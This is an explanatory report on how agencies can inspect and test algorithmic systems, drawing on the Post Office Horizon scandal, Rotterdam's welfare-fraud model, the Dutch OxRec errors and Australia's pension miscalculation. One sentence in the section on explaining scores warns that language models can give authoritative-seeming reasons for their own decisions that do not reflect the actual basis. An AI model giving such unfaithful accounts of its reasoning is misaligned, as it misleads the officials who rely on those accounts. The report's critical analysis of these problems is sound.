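When a branch reported a problem, Fujitsu's support staff opened an incident record called a PEAK. If the problem was new, they also added an entry to the Known Error Log, and later incident records referred back to that entry. Staff could then see that a loss in one branch resembled losses elsewhere. Subpostmasters could not make this connection, because each saw only one branch.

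The notes were often frank. In February 2006 Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote that one problem had been around for years and "affects a number of sites most weeks". Some notes recorded that engineers, or the Post Office's own auditors, had watched a fault occur. In some, staff debated whether to tell the Post Office or the subpostmasters about a fault. Fujitsu's staff sometimes established that the user could not be to blame and then closed the incident under a misleading code. Anyone at the Post Office who had received only a monthly count of closure codes would have concluded that subpostmasters kept making mistakes.

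The trial also examined remote access, the ability to reach a branch's transaction data from outside the branch. If Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, a shortfall was much weaker evidence against the subpostmaster. Fraser found that Fujitsu tried to hide its powers over branch data from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office. As a result, the Post Office had made misleading public statements. The true position emerged because Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, gave evidence.

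Fujitsu also kept records of operational changes that its staff proposed or requested. The Post Office handed over 2,590 of the requests on 18 April 2019, a week after the trial should have ended.

### What the Post Office looked at

The Post Office had two main sources for investigating a shortfall. Its own staff could use Credence, a management data system. Fujitsu held the audit data, a secure record of what happened at the counter, and the Post Office had to request it. Fujitsu handled a certain number of requests each year at no extra charge and charged for the rest. The parties could not agree on the price, but the figures they discussed were in the hundreds of pounds per request.

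A dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows that investigators could reach different conclusions depending on which source they used. A customer's £76.09 payment for a telephone bill was later missing from the branch's account, and Credence indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed it. He had already paid the Post Office the missing amount, but he denied reversing the payment and brought in a forensic accountant to protect his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed anything. If he had paid without objecting, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed, and the error in Credence would have gone unnoticed.

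The Post Office had earlier grounds to doubt Credence. In March 2011 the accountancy firm Ernst & Young found that an outside company's developers could move uncontrolled changes into the live system, and that several users could alter reports without a documented request, test or approval. Credence did not record every keystroke in a branch, and at the trial the Post Office's witnesses contradicted each other about whether it did.

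Internal documents suggest that the charges discouraged some requests for audit data. Fraser did not decide whether Fujitsu was entitled to charge, partly because Fujitsu was not represented at the trial. He held that the cost did not justify failing to consult the best evidence before suspending, dismissing or prosecuting someone.

### The Known Error Log and the contract

In April 2016 the subpostmasters' solicitors asked for the Known Error Log by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that the documents, "if they exist", were irrelevant. By October they accepted that the log existed but still called it irrelevant. In its formal defence of July 2017, the Post Office argued that the log was outside its control and concerned minor problems that could not affect branch accounts. At a hearing in October 2017, its barrister gave the example of a printer that someone has to kick. Asked whether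 the log held anything more serious, he said that the Post Office could not say more because "Fujitsu are the experts".

Fujitsu had supplied this description of the log, and it was badly wrong. The barrister suggested letting the two sides' computer experts inspect the log, and both found it highly relevant. The Post Office's expert called it "a rich source of evidence" and accepted that Horizon had contained at least 11 bugs. The subpostmasters' expert noticed that the log referred to incident records, which led the Post Office to disclose more than 218,000 of them in September 2018.

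The claim about control was wrong too. Under its contract with Fujitsu, the Post Office was entitled to data, technical reports and expert witnesses in any court case or dispute. The Post Office's lawyers and independent experts were also entitled to see Fujitsu's records and get help from staff who understood them. The version in force was dated two weeks before the defence in which the Post Office denied control, and Fraser thought that earlier versions, going back to 2006, had probably contained the same clause. If so, the Post Office could have used it in every prosecution since then. Its lawyers showed the court the contract only on the last day of evidence, for another purpose, and the Post Office then conceded the point.

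Even a clear right did not guarantee a complete answer. The subpostmasters received about 5,000 further entries from the log in October 2019, months after the trial. Fujitsu had previously told the Post Office that it had not kept these entries.

### Findings of the court and the inquiry

Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was not robust. He considered the online version that replaced it in 2010 better but still questionable, and accepted that the 2017 version was far more robust. He also criticised the Post Office's "institutional obstinacy".

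Fujitsu's inaccurate answers only partly explain why the Post Office misdescribed the log and remote access. In November 2015 a senior Post Office official listed a "failure to be open and honest" about Horizon's problems among the lessons to learn. On 1 July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about a fault. A colleague ordered an urgent review, but later that day told the staff to stand down. The Post Office blacked out much of the email chain, and no witness explained the reversal. That month the board approved a strategy that described the company's IT as not fit for purpose.

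The public inquiry into Horizon, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. Payne reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025) that the company still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Fujitsu's employees knew that the system was "afflicted by bugs, errors and defects", according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The inquiry's finding covers both Post Office employees who knew about the errors and those who should have known but did not, and better access to Fujitsu's records would have helped only the second group.

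The first volume mainly concerns the victims' suffering and compensation. The other five will cover events in order from the creation of Horizon, and should show more precisely who knew what and when. The chairman wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (8 July 2026) that he would publish all five together and was still some months from finishing. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intends to criticise, and their replies may change his conclusions. More than 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

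### What to ask for in a contract

Suppose the agency that runs the heating allowance had bought its program from a company. The table shows what its officials could find out about the roofer under different contract terms, and why each term might still not be enough.

| Term | What officials could learn | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The program divides income by the number of weeks reported | It may describe what the supplier intended and not what the program does |
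| Source code | The `count` function skips weeks without pay | Someone must be able to read it, and it must match the version in use |
| Logs | On 4 March the program divided this man's $2,400 by four | The supplier must have designed the program to record intermediate steps |
| Test copy | Four payslips of $600 lead to a refusal, but adding eight zeros leads to a payment | Someone must think of trying both, and the result does not show the cause |
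| Duty to report faults | Another customer has complained about blank weeks | The supplier may decide that the problem is trivial |

For a small agency buying a benefits calculator, a test copy of the software is probably the best thing to request. A caseworker can use it without reading code, and the supplier reveals little of the software's design. A test copy would have been less useful for the Post Office's Horizon system, where some faults appeared only in certain branches at certain times. The Post Office needed the incident records and audit data.

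The duty to report faults needs careful drafting. Fujitsu told the Post Office that its log dealt with minor issues, so a clause requiring it to report "serious" faults might not have produced any reports. A better clause would cover any fault that could change a person's result or balance, even if the supplier has fixed it or believes the user was to blame. It would also cover faults that other customers found in the same product, set a deadline for reporting, and require a list of the cases affected.

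If the supplier's staff can alter live data, the contract should require them to record each change, who made it and why, and let the agency see those records without asking first. Horizon's history also suggests including routine requests for data in the overall price, since a fee for each request gives officials a reason not to make one. The right of access should apply at all times. The clause the court relied on in Fujitsu's contract concerned disputes, and by the time a dispute begins, an agency is already defending its decisions.

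The contract also has to cover everyone who holds part of the knowledge. In Arkansas, one group had written the algorithm and a software company had programmed it, so an agreement with the company alone might not have given the state an explanation of the design. An agency should also specify how long the supplier keeps its records, and should receive copies before the contract ends, because records can go missing, as entries in Fujitsu's log did.

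An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. By January 2017 the Post Office's executives expected tough negotiations because they did "not hold the power" and they believed Fujitsu saw the existing contract as a "cash cow". They thought their only choice, if Fujitsu would not cooperate, was to start building an alternative.

### Suppliers' reasons for confidentiality

A company that has spent years developing an assessment tool may sell it to many states. If one state passed the design to a competitor, or used it to build its own version, the company could lose the business that paid for the work. This risk is a good reason to keep the code from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from the agency, which can sign a confidentiality agreement or read the code on the supplier's premises. Merigoux and colleagues read the French directorate's code on similar terms, and the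 subpostmasters' expert first inspected the Known Error Log at Fujitsu's offices.

However, officials who understand a decision are little help to the person affected if they have promised not to explain it. Idaho based people's care budgets on a proprietary form and did not give them a copy. Brown and colleagues argue that proprietary claims should not prevent people from getting the information they need to challenge a decision. An agency can reasonably agree to keep source code confidential, but not the rule it applied or the answers it relied on.

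Suppliers of fraud-detection software can argue that people who learn the rules will evade them. This may justify withholding details from claimants, but not from caseworkers and auditors, who are not the software's targets. Public access to a program's code, which campaigners have demanded for the Spanish electricity-discount program, is a separate question.

A more difficult objection is that access could make a supplier's engineers less honest. Fujitsu's incident records were valuable to the court because staff wrote them candidly. Engineers who expect the customer's lawyers to read every note may write less, or discuss problems by telephone. No contract can fully prevent this, but an agency can reduce the risk by requesting formal reports of faults that affect people and inspecting working notes only in a sample of cases or after a dispute. It would also help for the contract to penalise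 concealing a fault more heavily than having one.

Answering questions also takes the supplier time, and its records may include information about other customers. These are reasons to agree on a price and a way to remove that information, but neither justifies refusing access altogether.

### Access without the skill to use it

The Post Office told a court that it had no contractual right to the Known Error Log, but it did. Fraser saw "a worrying lack of knowledge" about both Horizon and Fujitsu's record-keeping. A Fujitsu manual had already described the log in January 2001. In a January 2017 paper, the Post Office's own managers mentioned a "lack of PO technical competence", although its competence may have improved since.

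Even if Fujitsu had handed over its incident records, the Post Office would still have had to work out which ones mattered. At five minutes each, one person would need more than ten years of full-time work to read 218,000 of them. An investigator could narrow the search, for example, by starting with a known error that affects balances and following the references to every branch that reported it. The experts in the litigation worked in roughly this way. The Post Office's own expert found bugs too, so it could evidently hire someone with the skill it lacked, but it hired him to defend a lawsuit, long after most of the prosecutions.

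Idaho's home-care system shows that owning a tool is not enough either. The state's health agency had commissioned its own budget tool. An assessor filled in a proprietary form and typed the scores into the tool, which calculated a budget from a proprietary database. More than 4,000 people joined a class action over the resulting cuts. The judge found that the developers had used a small, unrepresentative set of data, and that copying so much information by hand made errors very likely. Brown and colleagues report that Idaho knew it had to recalibrate the tool every year to reflect current costs but did not. It also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs. Officials could have checked this without seeing any code by comparing a sample of budgets with what the same people's care cost.

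An agency needs at least one person who understands both the benefit and the software well enough to try unusual cases, ask for the records behind a strange result and recognise an evasive answer. That person also needs the authority to bring in outside experts before anyone sues. The agency doesn't need to employ enough engineers to rebuild its supplier's product. Where many states use the same assessment tool, they could share the cost of a small team to test it.

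## Understanding systems that learned their rules from data

The consultancy Accenture built the first version of a welfare-fraud model for the Dutch city of Rotterdam. The city took over development in 2018 and from then on had the code and the data itself. Even so, half the people in the data had a 0 in the native-language field, and the city could not say what the 0 meant.

A missing code list is a familiar documentation problem. Learned models add another, because an algorithm set their numerical values to fit past cases, and no statute, manual or analyst's note specifies what those values should be.

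### How decision trees score a person

Suppose the agency that pays the heating allowance wants to choose which recipients to check for fraud. It gives a training algorithm the files of people it investigated in the past, each with the label "fraud" or "no fraud". The algorithm builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and picks the questions that best separate the two labels. It then builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct what remains, and so on. This method, gradient boosting, is the one Rotterdam used. Here are two invented trees:

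```
Tree 1: Under 35?
  yes -> Moved in the past year?   yes +0.4   no +0.1
  no  -> Behind on bills?          yes +0.2   no -0.3

Tree 2: Has children?
  yes -> Moved in the past year?   yes -0.2   no +0.1
  no  -> Shares a home?            yes +0.3   no -0.2
```

One applicant is a 29-year-old mother who moved four months ago. The first tree gives her +0.4 and the second −0.2, for a total of 0.2. A standard formula converts this total into a risk score between 0 and 1, which for her is 0.55.

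Each tree is easy to read. In the first, a recent move raises the score of anyone under 35. But once the agency adds the trees together, a recent move no longer raises the score of everyone under 35, as the totals for three people show.

| Person | Moved in the past year | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| 29, has a child | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 29, no child, lives alone | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 50, has a child, up to date with bills | −0.5 | −0.2 |

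Moving doesn't change the mother's score, but it raises the childless person's by 0.3 and lowers the older parent's by 0.3. With two trees, anyone can work this out in a few minutes. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and drew on 315 facts about a person. An official could read all of the questions, up to 4,500 of them, and calculate one person's score by hand, but would still not have a general statement, such as "moving raises the score", that a lawyer could assess. No exact number of trees separates models that can be inspected from those that can't, and Rystrøm and colleagues describe the difference as a matter of degree.

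There is also no right answer to check a single score against. An official can divide the roofer's income by twelve and prove that the agency was wrong, but nobody can work out from the law whether the mother should have scored 0.55, because the score is a prediction based on people with similar records. Even if she turns out to be innocent, it would take a pattern across many cases to show that the model is faulty.

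### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 to 2021 it used the model to help decide whom to investigate, alongside random selection and checks on particular groups. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how their newsroom, Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model, its code and its training data after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of a file of charts.

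The model ranked every recipient by risk. Those in the top 10% could be investigated, and the city selected about 1,000 people a year on average. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors.

The 315 inputs included age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of the inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Caseworkers could also write general comments, but the software turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their comments fed a fraud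 score.

The training data also had faults. It covered 12,707 people the city had investigated, some at random, some after anonymous tips and some because they belonged to a group under scrutiny that year. If tips uncovered more violations than random checks, and neighbours reported women more often, the algorithm would associate being a woman with fraud even if women broke the rules no more often than men. The label covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes on forms. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients.

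Age had by far the greatest influence on the score, and young people scored highest. But only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Without reading any of the 500 trees, an official could have found this shortage by counting birth dates, and the problem with comments by reading how the software prepared its data.

According to the city's internal documents, the model was only 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would have raised that share from about 21 in 100 to about 32, and the other 68 people would have been investigated for nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure, but the model performed poorly even by that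 figure.

### Rescoring 12,707 people

The reporters could not read the model's logic from its trees either, so they ran experiments on it. They compared how often different groups of real people scored in the top 10%. Then they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, kept everything else the same, and scored both. They repeated this test for each variable.

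The two methods can give very different answers. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the reporters changed only whether people had a child, the ratio fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. The opposite happened with gender. Women scored on average 0.01 higher than men, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other differences between men and women had partly hidden its effect.

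Language mattered more. About 20 variables concerned language, and people with poor Dutch on these measures were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as those with good Dutch. Combining characteristics widened the gaps further. When the reporters gave everyone in the data the profile of a migrant mother, more than five times as many people crossed the threshold as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

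These results show how the model scored people, but not whether those scores were accurate. The city withheld the fraud labels for privacy reasons, so the reporters could not check whether the groups with high scores had broken the rules more often. Even the labels would not have settled that question, because recorded fraud depends partly on where investigators looked. Some of the invented people were also implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child, and the model's scores for them may mean little. But when the reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data, they mostly got similar results.

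### What the city knew

Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model flagged people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The handbook for its data scientists did not mention the test, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. But the Pulitzer Center also reports that the city ran similar tests and found that some groups were overrepresented. The city then removed some variables that could stand in for ethnicity and went on using the model. In 2021, city councillor Richard Moti still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

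The Netherlands Court of Audit examined the model's list of variables, without running the model, and singled out fluency in Dutch as one that could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

Accounts differ on why the city suspended the model in 2021. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own tests had revealed bias it could not remove, while the Pulitzer Center attributes the decision to a critical external review. Both may have contributed. The city had already changed the selection of variables four times, so it had probably recognised at least some of the bias well before 2021. The model's complexity may explain why these repairs failed. If officials remove one language variable, hundreds of trees can still use other variables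 that carry much the same information. But the complexity does not explain why the city kept investigating people based on the scores while it attempted the repairs.

### OxRec, a simple formula with the wrong numbers

The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. In 2018 they began using OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within two years, based on 13 characteristics. Each answer has a weight, and the formula turns the weights into a probability and a category of low, medium or high risk. The weights came from data, but anyone can look them up in a scientific journal. Staff used the tool about 43,500 times a year.

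Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report that the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, found three faults in the software:

- It used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round.
- It counted people who had spent less than six months in prison as people who had not been in prison at all.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512, although the published weight was 0.571.

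The second fault had no effect on the people it concerned, because the first fault switched them back to the correct formula. Repairing only the first fault would have given them wrong scores, much as Australia's repair of the Penalty Zone created a new error.

All three faults had been in the software since 2018. The inspectorate told the organisations' boards about its first findings in July 2025, so the faults took about seven years to discover. The organisations repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the government's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), the state secretary told a member of parliament that the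 service could not responsibly have paused the tool any sooner, because staff needed new working arrangements.

The service had also changed the formula in ways that the journal article did not provide for. To avoid discriminating, it left out migration background by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants, which was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis, for example, received scores that were too low. Dropping a variable properly requires recalculating all the weights without it, which the service did not do. Its definitions of 11 of the 13 characteristics also differed from the original ones.

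To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate ran the intended and the actual calculations on every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million. The two calculations gave different risk categories for 21% of combinations for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the actual category was usually too low. The simulation counted rare combinations the same as common ones, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower, although both the inspectorate and the government describe these figures as shares of cases.

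The government says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice, because a probation officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed. That is probably true of the advice, but the inspectorate thought the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to recalculate the weights. If the service kept each person's answers, it could also recalculate their scores and find out who had been in the wrong category.

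Publishing the formula exposed one of OxRec's weaknesses. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that it used a score for a person's neighbourhood, which could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. But van Dijck could not have found the swapped formulas by reading the journal, which printed them correctly. To find that error, someone had to compare the published formula with the running software, which would have taken minutes with 13 inputs. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to catch the error.

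### Choosing a simpler model

Although OxRec went wrong, it is a good argument for inspectable models. Once the inspectorate had the code, it could identify each fault and how to fix it. Nobody could list the wrong weights in Rotterdam's model this way, because no one had published the right ones to compare them with. A simple formula also lets staff see why a score is high, but only if they can see the weights, and OxRec's software did not show probation officers the weights.

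Critics of simple models usually object that they predict less well. Rystrøm and colleagues call this trade-off a technical inevitability, and add that a simple model may achieve acceptable results by fitting the majority and ignoring small groups. The size of the trade-off depends on the data. Rotterdam could have trained a formula with 15 or 20 variables on the same 12,707 people and compared it with the 500 trees. The trees did only modestly better than chance, so replacing them with a formula could not have lost much accuracy.

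A simple score can still be invalid. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and a short program that scored benefit recipients for fraud risk. Anyone with access to the spreadsheet could have read it during that time, and its calculations were simple enough for reporters to reconstruct. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the results as "random and prejudiced".

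A simple model can also escape scrutiny because officials do not regard it as AI. The probation service argued that OxRec was not an AI system because it did not keep learning, and so took no steps to prepare for the European Union's AI Act. The inspectorate disagreed and classed it as high-risk AI, though most duties for an existing system like OxRec apply only from August 2030. Lawyers still discuss where classical statistics ends and AI begins. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, discusses this question using OxRec as an example.

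### Explaining a single score

An agency that keeps a complex model can add software that explains individual scores. One common method changes a fact about a person and scores them again to see how the score changes. Another compares the person's score with that of a reference person and divides the difference among the facts that differ between them.

Such explanations need care because they can depend on the order in which the software changes a person's details, as the two invented trees show. The 29-year-old mother who moved recently has a total of 0.2, while a 29-year-old who has no child, lives alone and hasn't moved has a total of −0.1. If the software starts with the second person and changes the child first, the total rises to 0.2 and changing the move then adds nothing, so having a child appears to explain the whole difference of 0.3. If it changes the move first, the move appears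 to explain the whole difference. A popular technique, Shapley values, averages over all possible orders and assigns 0.15 to each factor.

All three answers are arithmetically correct. The mother's score would stay the same if the agency corrected a mistake in her moving date, but a caseworker who reads "moved recently: +0.15" may reasonably expect it to fall. The Pulitzer Center presents Rotterdam's rankings in a similar way. It starts with a typical 30-year-old man and reports that changing his gender to female moves him up 4,542 places, adding two children moves him up another 2,134, and so on. The number of places gained at each step may depend on the order of the steps.

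Explanations are most useful when a fact is wrong, and much less useful when the rule is wrong. If a person's high score depends on her having three children and she has one, a caseworker can correct the record. An explanation of an OxRec score would have described the swapped formula accurately, and it would have looked reasonable to anyone who did not know which formula applied to whom. In Rotterdam, an explanation might have listed the code 0 for native language as a reason, which would at least have led someone to ask what the code meant.

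Language models can turn such lists into fluent prose, or give reasons for their own decisions. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these reasons can seem authoritative even though they may not reflect the actual basis of a decision. An agency that wants readable explanations is safer having the model rephrase numbers from a separate calculation than asking it to explain its own decision.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

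A series of experiments suggests that seeing a model's logic can make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Those who saw the short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But when the model made a large mistake, participants who saw its formula were less able to detect and correct it than those who didn't. The researchers thought the extra information had overloaded the participants.

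Another study from 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, gave people three tasks with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Some results are more positive. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People were less likely to accept the AI's answers blindly when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze alone.

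This condition helps explain the different findings, and it suggests that explanations will be less useful for fraud scores. A person can follow a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall. A caseworker who learns that a score is high because of age and a recent move cannot check the score in this way, since both facts can be correct and the person innocent. Explanations should work better for a benefit calculation, because the caseworker can redo the sum. None of the three experiments involved caseworkers handling real files, so experienced officials might do better, or might have less time to check.

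The probation service allows a weak comparison between tools with visible and hidden weights. Besides OxRec, whose weights staff could not see, the service uses three scoring tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and these show how many points each answer adds. Staff's final judgement matched those three tools in 82.1% of cases and OxRec in 78%. The tools and the people assessed differ too much to attribute the gap to the visible points, but there is no sign that showing the points made staff disagree more often.

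The service's training probably didn't help. A podcast for staff compared their judgement without OxRec to tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who rated someone's risk as medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether OxRec's percentage was within a point or two of the next category and adjust their judgement accordingly. The software had calculated that percentage with the wrong formula, and in the inspectorate's simulation the average error for general reoffending was about five points.

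### Testing the model by group and over time

The methods that revealed most about Rotterdam's model tested it as a whole. An agency can run the same tests without understanding any of the model's decision trees, and it can also use the results of its investigations, which the reporters did not have. Suppose a model flags 20% of young recipients and 10% of older ones. If investigators find violations in 30% of the flagged people in both groups, the higher flagging rate for the young may reflect a real difference in how often people break the rules. If they find violations in 15% of the flagged young people and 30% of the flagged older people, the model probably overestimates the risk that young people break the rules.

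This comparison covers only people whom the model flagged, so it does not measure violations among the rest. The agency must keep investigating some people at random to estimate those. Rotterdam did so throughout, and could have used the results to check both groups. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

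Group tests reveal only the differences that someone thinks to test for. A model may treat women and migrants fairly on average but treat migrant women unfairly, and 315 variables allow far more combinations than anyone could examine. The reporters chose which combinations to test partly from interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations, which were a better guide than the variable list alone. Testing also cannot establish whether a difference is lawful. The Dutch human rights institute considers neighbourhood and income likely stand-ins for race or nationality, which an agency may use only under strict conditions, such as proof that they substantially improve the predictions. The probation service had never compared OxRec's predictions with and without neighbourhood and income.

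An agency also has to repeat its tests, because the model or the population may change. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the variables in the 2020–2021 version matched those of 2017–2018, so a test that found no problems in one version would have been little evidence about the next. OxRec's weights did not change, but they came from people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and in 2025 the service was still applying them to Dutch suspects who had not been convicted.

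The developers had tested OxRec on Dutch data before its introduction. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. This chance was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The developers also found the predicted risks were too high and lowered everyone's in the same way. After that, nobody checked whether the predictions were still accurate.

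Even regular checks of this kind would have been slow. OxRec predicts behaviour over two years, so the service could not have fully checked a prediction made in January 2019 until January 2021. The service could have found the swap on the day the tool went live by comparing the software with the published formula.

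## Testing whether the system's results are correct

Anyone could have checked OxRec against the formula printed in a journal. Most benefit systems have no equivalent publication, so an official who doubts a payment must check it in other ways. She can compare it with what the same software paid before a change or with what a second system pays, have reviewers check a sample of files, or work out the payment herself from the law. Australia's pension agency overlooked one error for about a decade because it used some of these methods badly and hardly used others.

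### Superannuation left out of the pension

The age pension is a means-tested payment for Australians aged 67 and over. About 2.67 million people received it in June 2025. Services Australia assesses claims with the Income Security Integrated System (ISIS), which is more than 40 years old. ISIS applies the means test and calculates each person's fortnightly payment.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Administration of the Age Pension* (2026) reports that Services Australia told the auditors in November 2024 that, because of the age of the ISIS system, "there is no available documentation that lists the business rules for age pension". The rules ISIS applies exist only in its source code. The employment department at least had a catalogue of 368 rules, though a poor one, to compare with its software.

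The error concerned superannuation, the retirement savings that Australians build up while they work, which can count in the means test. In June 2010 Services Australia's predecessor released new software that automatically moved some people from another social security payment to the age pension. For some of them, ISIS left out their superannuation, although the agency already had the details, so they appeared poorer than they were and some received too much pension.

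| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | The new software goes live, and the error probably begins |
| May 2019 | ISIS leaves out the superannuation of an applicant whose case leads to a repair |
| December 2019 | The agency releases the repair and considers the problem solved |
| April 2021 | Similar cases appear, and the agency formally identifies a fault in the system |
| May 2021 and April 2022 | More cases appear |
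| December 2022 | The agency releases a second repair, after which it receives no further reports |
| January 2023 | The agency counts 175,032 affected recipients since 2010 |

If the formal identification in April 2021 counts as the discovery, discovery took almost 11 years and correction took 20 months. But someone must have recognised a fault by December 2019, since a repair requires a known fault. On that reading, discovery took at most nine and a half years and correction took at least three. Either way, most of the delay came before discovery.

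The agency first estimated potential overpayments at 37 million Australian dollars. It later waived all 26,409 overpayments, worth $19.8 million, an average of about $750 each. If each overpayment went to a different person, about 15% of the affected recipients were overpaid. The others probably had so little superannuation that counting it would not have changed their pension.

### Rerunning known cases after a change

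Regression testing could have caught the error before it affected anyone. Suppose a tester in 2010 had created a test record for a woman who received a disability payment and had $400,000 in superannuation, recorded the pension she should receive on reaching pension age, and then used the new software to move her to the pension. If the software paid her more than the recorded amount, the tester would have known that the new transfer process had lost something.

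The specification for the 2010 release recommended rigorous regression testing and said that staff would monitor the transfers closely in the first few weeks. When Services Australia reviewed the error in January 2025, it concluded that the testing had been insufficient, but described deficiencies in the testing only as "plausible". After almost 15 years, it apparently could not establish exactly what the testers had done.

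Testing finds only the faults that the test cases trigger. The same review described the agency's testing as highly manual and labour-intensive, and unable to detect problems that affect a small percentage of recipients. This limitation may also explain why the first repair failed. The applicant from May 2019 was an obvious test case, and the repaired software could have handled her file correctly while still failing for people whose records differed from hers.

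The expected results can also be wrong. If the testers of the heating allowance program had stored the roofer's refusal as the expected result, any later version that refused him would have passed the test. A programmer who corrected the average would have made the test fail, and might have thought the correction was a mistake. An agency whose rules exist only in the code is especially likely to store wrong results this way, because the system itself is the easiest source of expected results.

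### Running two systems side by side

An agency that replaces its software can run the same cases through the old and new systems and compare the results before the new one makes any payments. This covers far more cases than a tester could invent, including unusual combinations of circumstances, and officials need to examine only the cases where the results differ.

Suppose the heating allowance agency commissions a replacement program, written from the statute, that always divides by twelve. The agency runs 10,000 old applications through both programs, and the results differ for 400. An official notices that nearly all 400 applicants had weeks without pay. She works through the roofer's file by hand and finds that the old program is wrong. If the new programmers had copied the old business rule instead, the results would have matched for all 10,000 applications, and the wrong ones would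 have seemed correct.

Australia's government began a program to replace ISIS in 2015. In 2022 Services Australia piloted a new calculation engine, and the trial showed that it could not assess age pension payments accurately. The following year, the agency gave up on retiring ISIS. But ISIS was also miscalculating some pensions until December 2022. Comparing the new engine's results with those from ISIS would have made the engine look wrong whenever it correctly counted superannuation that ISIS ignored.

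The new engine may still have been poor, but this does mean that someone who knows the law has to rule on each disagreement between two such systems. For the age pension, that is a lot of work. The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for pension policy, told its minister in 2025 that the main Act had last been overhauled 34 years earlier and that parliament had amended it hundreds of times since.

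### How many files to check

Services Australia checks its payments mainly by sampling. Each year reviewers look into the circumstances of several thousand randomly chosen pensioners and reassess what each should have received in a particular fortnight. In 2023–24 they reviewed 3,311 people and found that 953 (29%) had received the wrong amount. Most of these errors were small, since the agency estimated that it had paid about 97% of the money correctly.

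The Australian National Audit Office reported that the samples from 2010 to 2022 never revealed the superannuation overpayments, and that the agency's published estimates of wrong payments did not include them. The samples may have been too small to reveal them.

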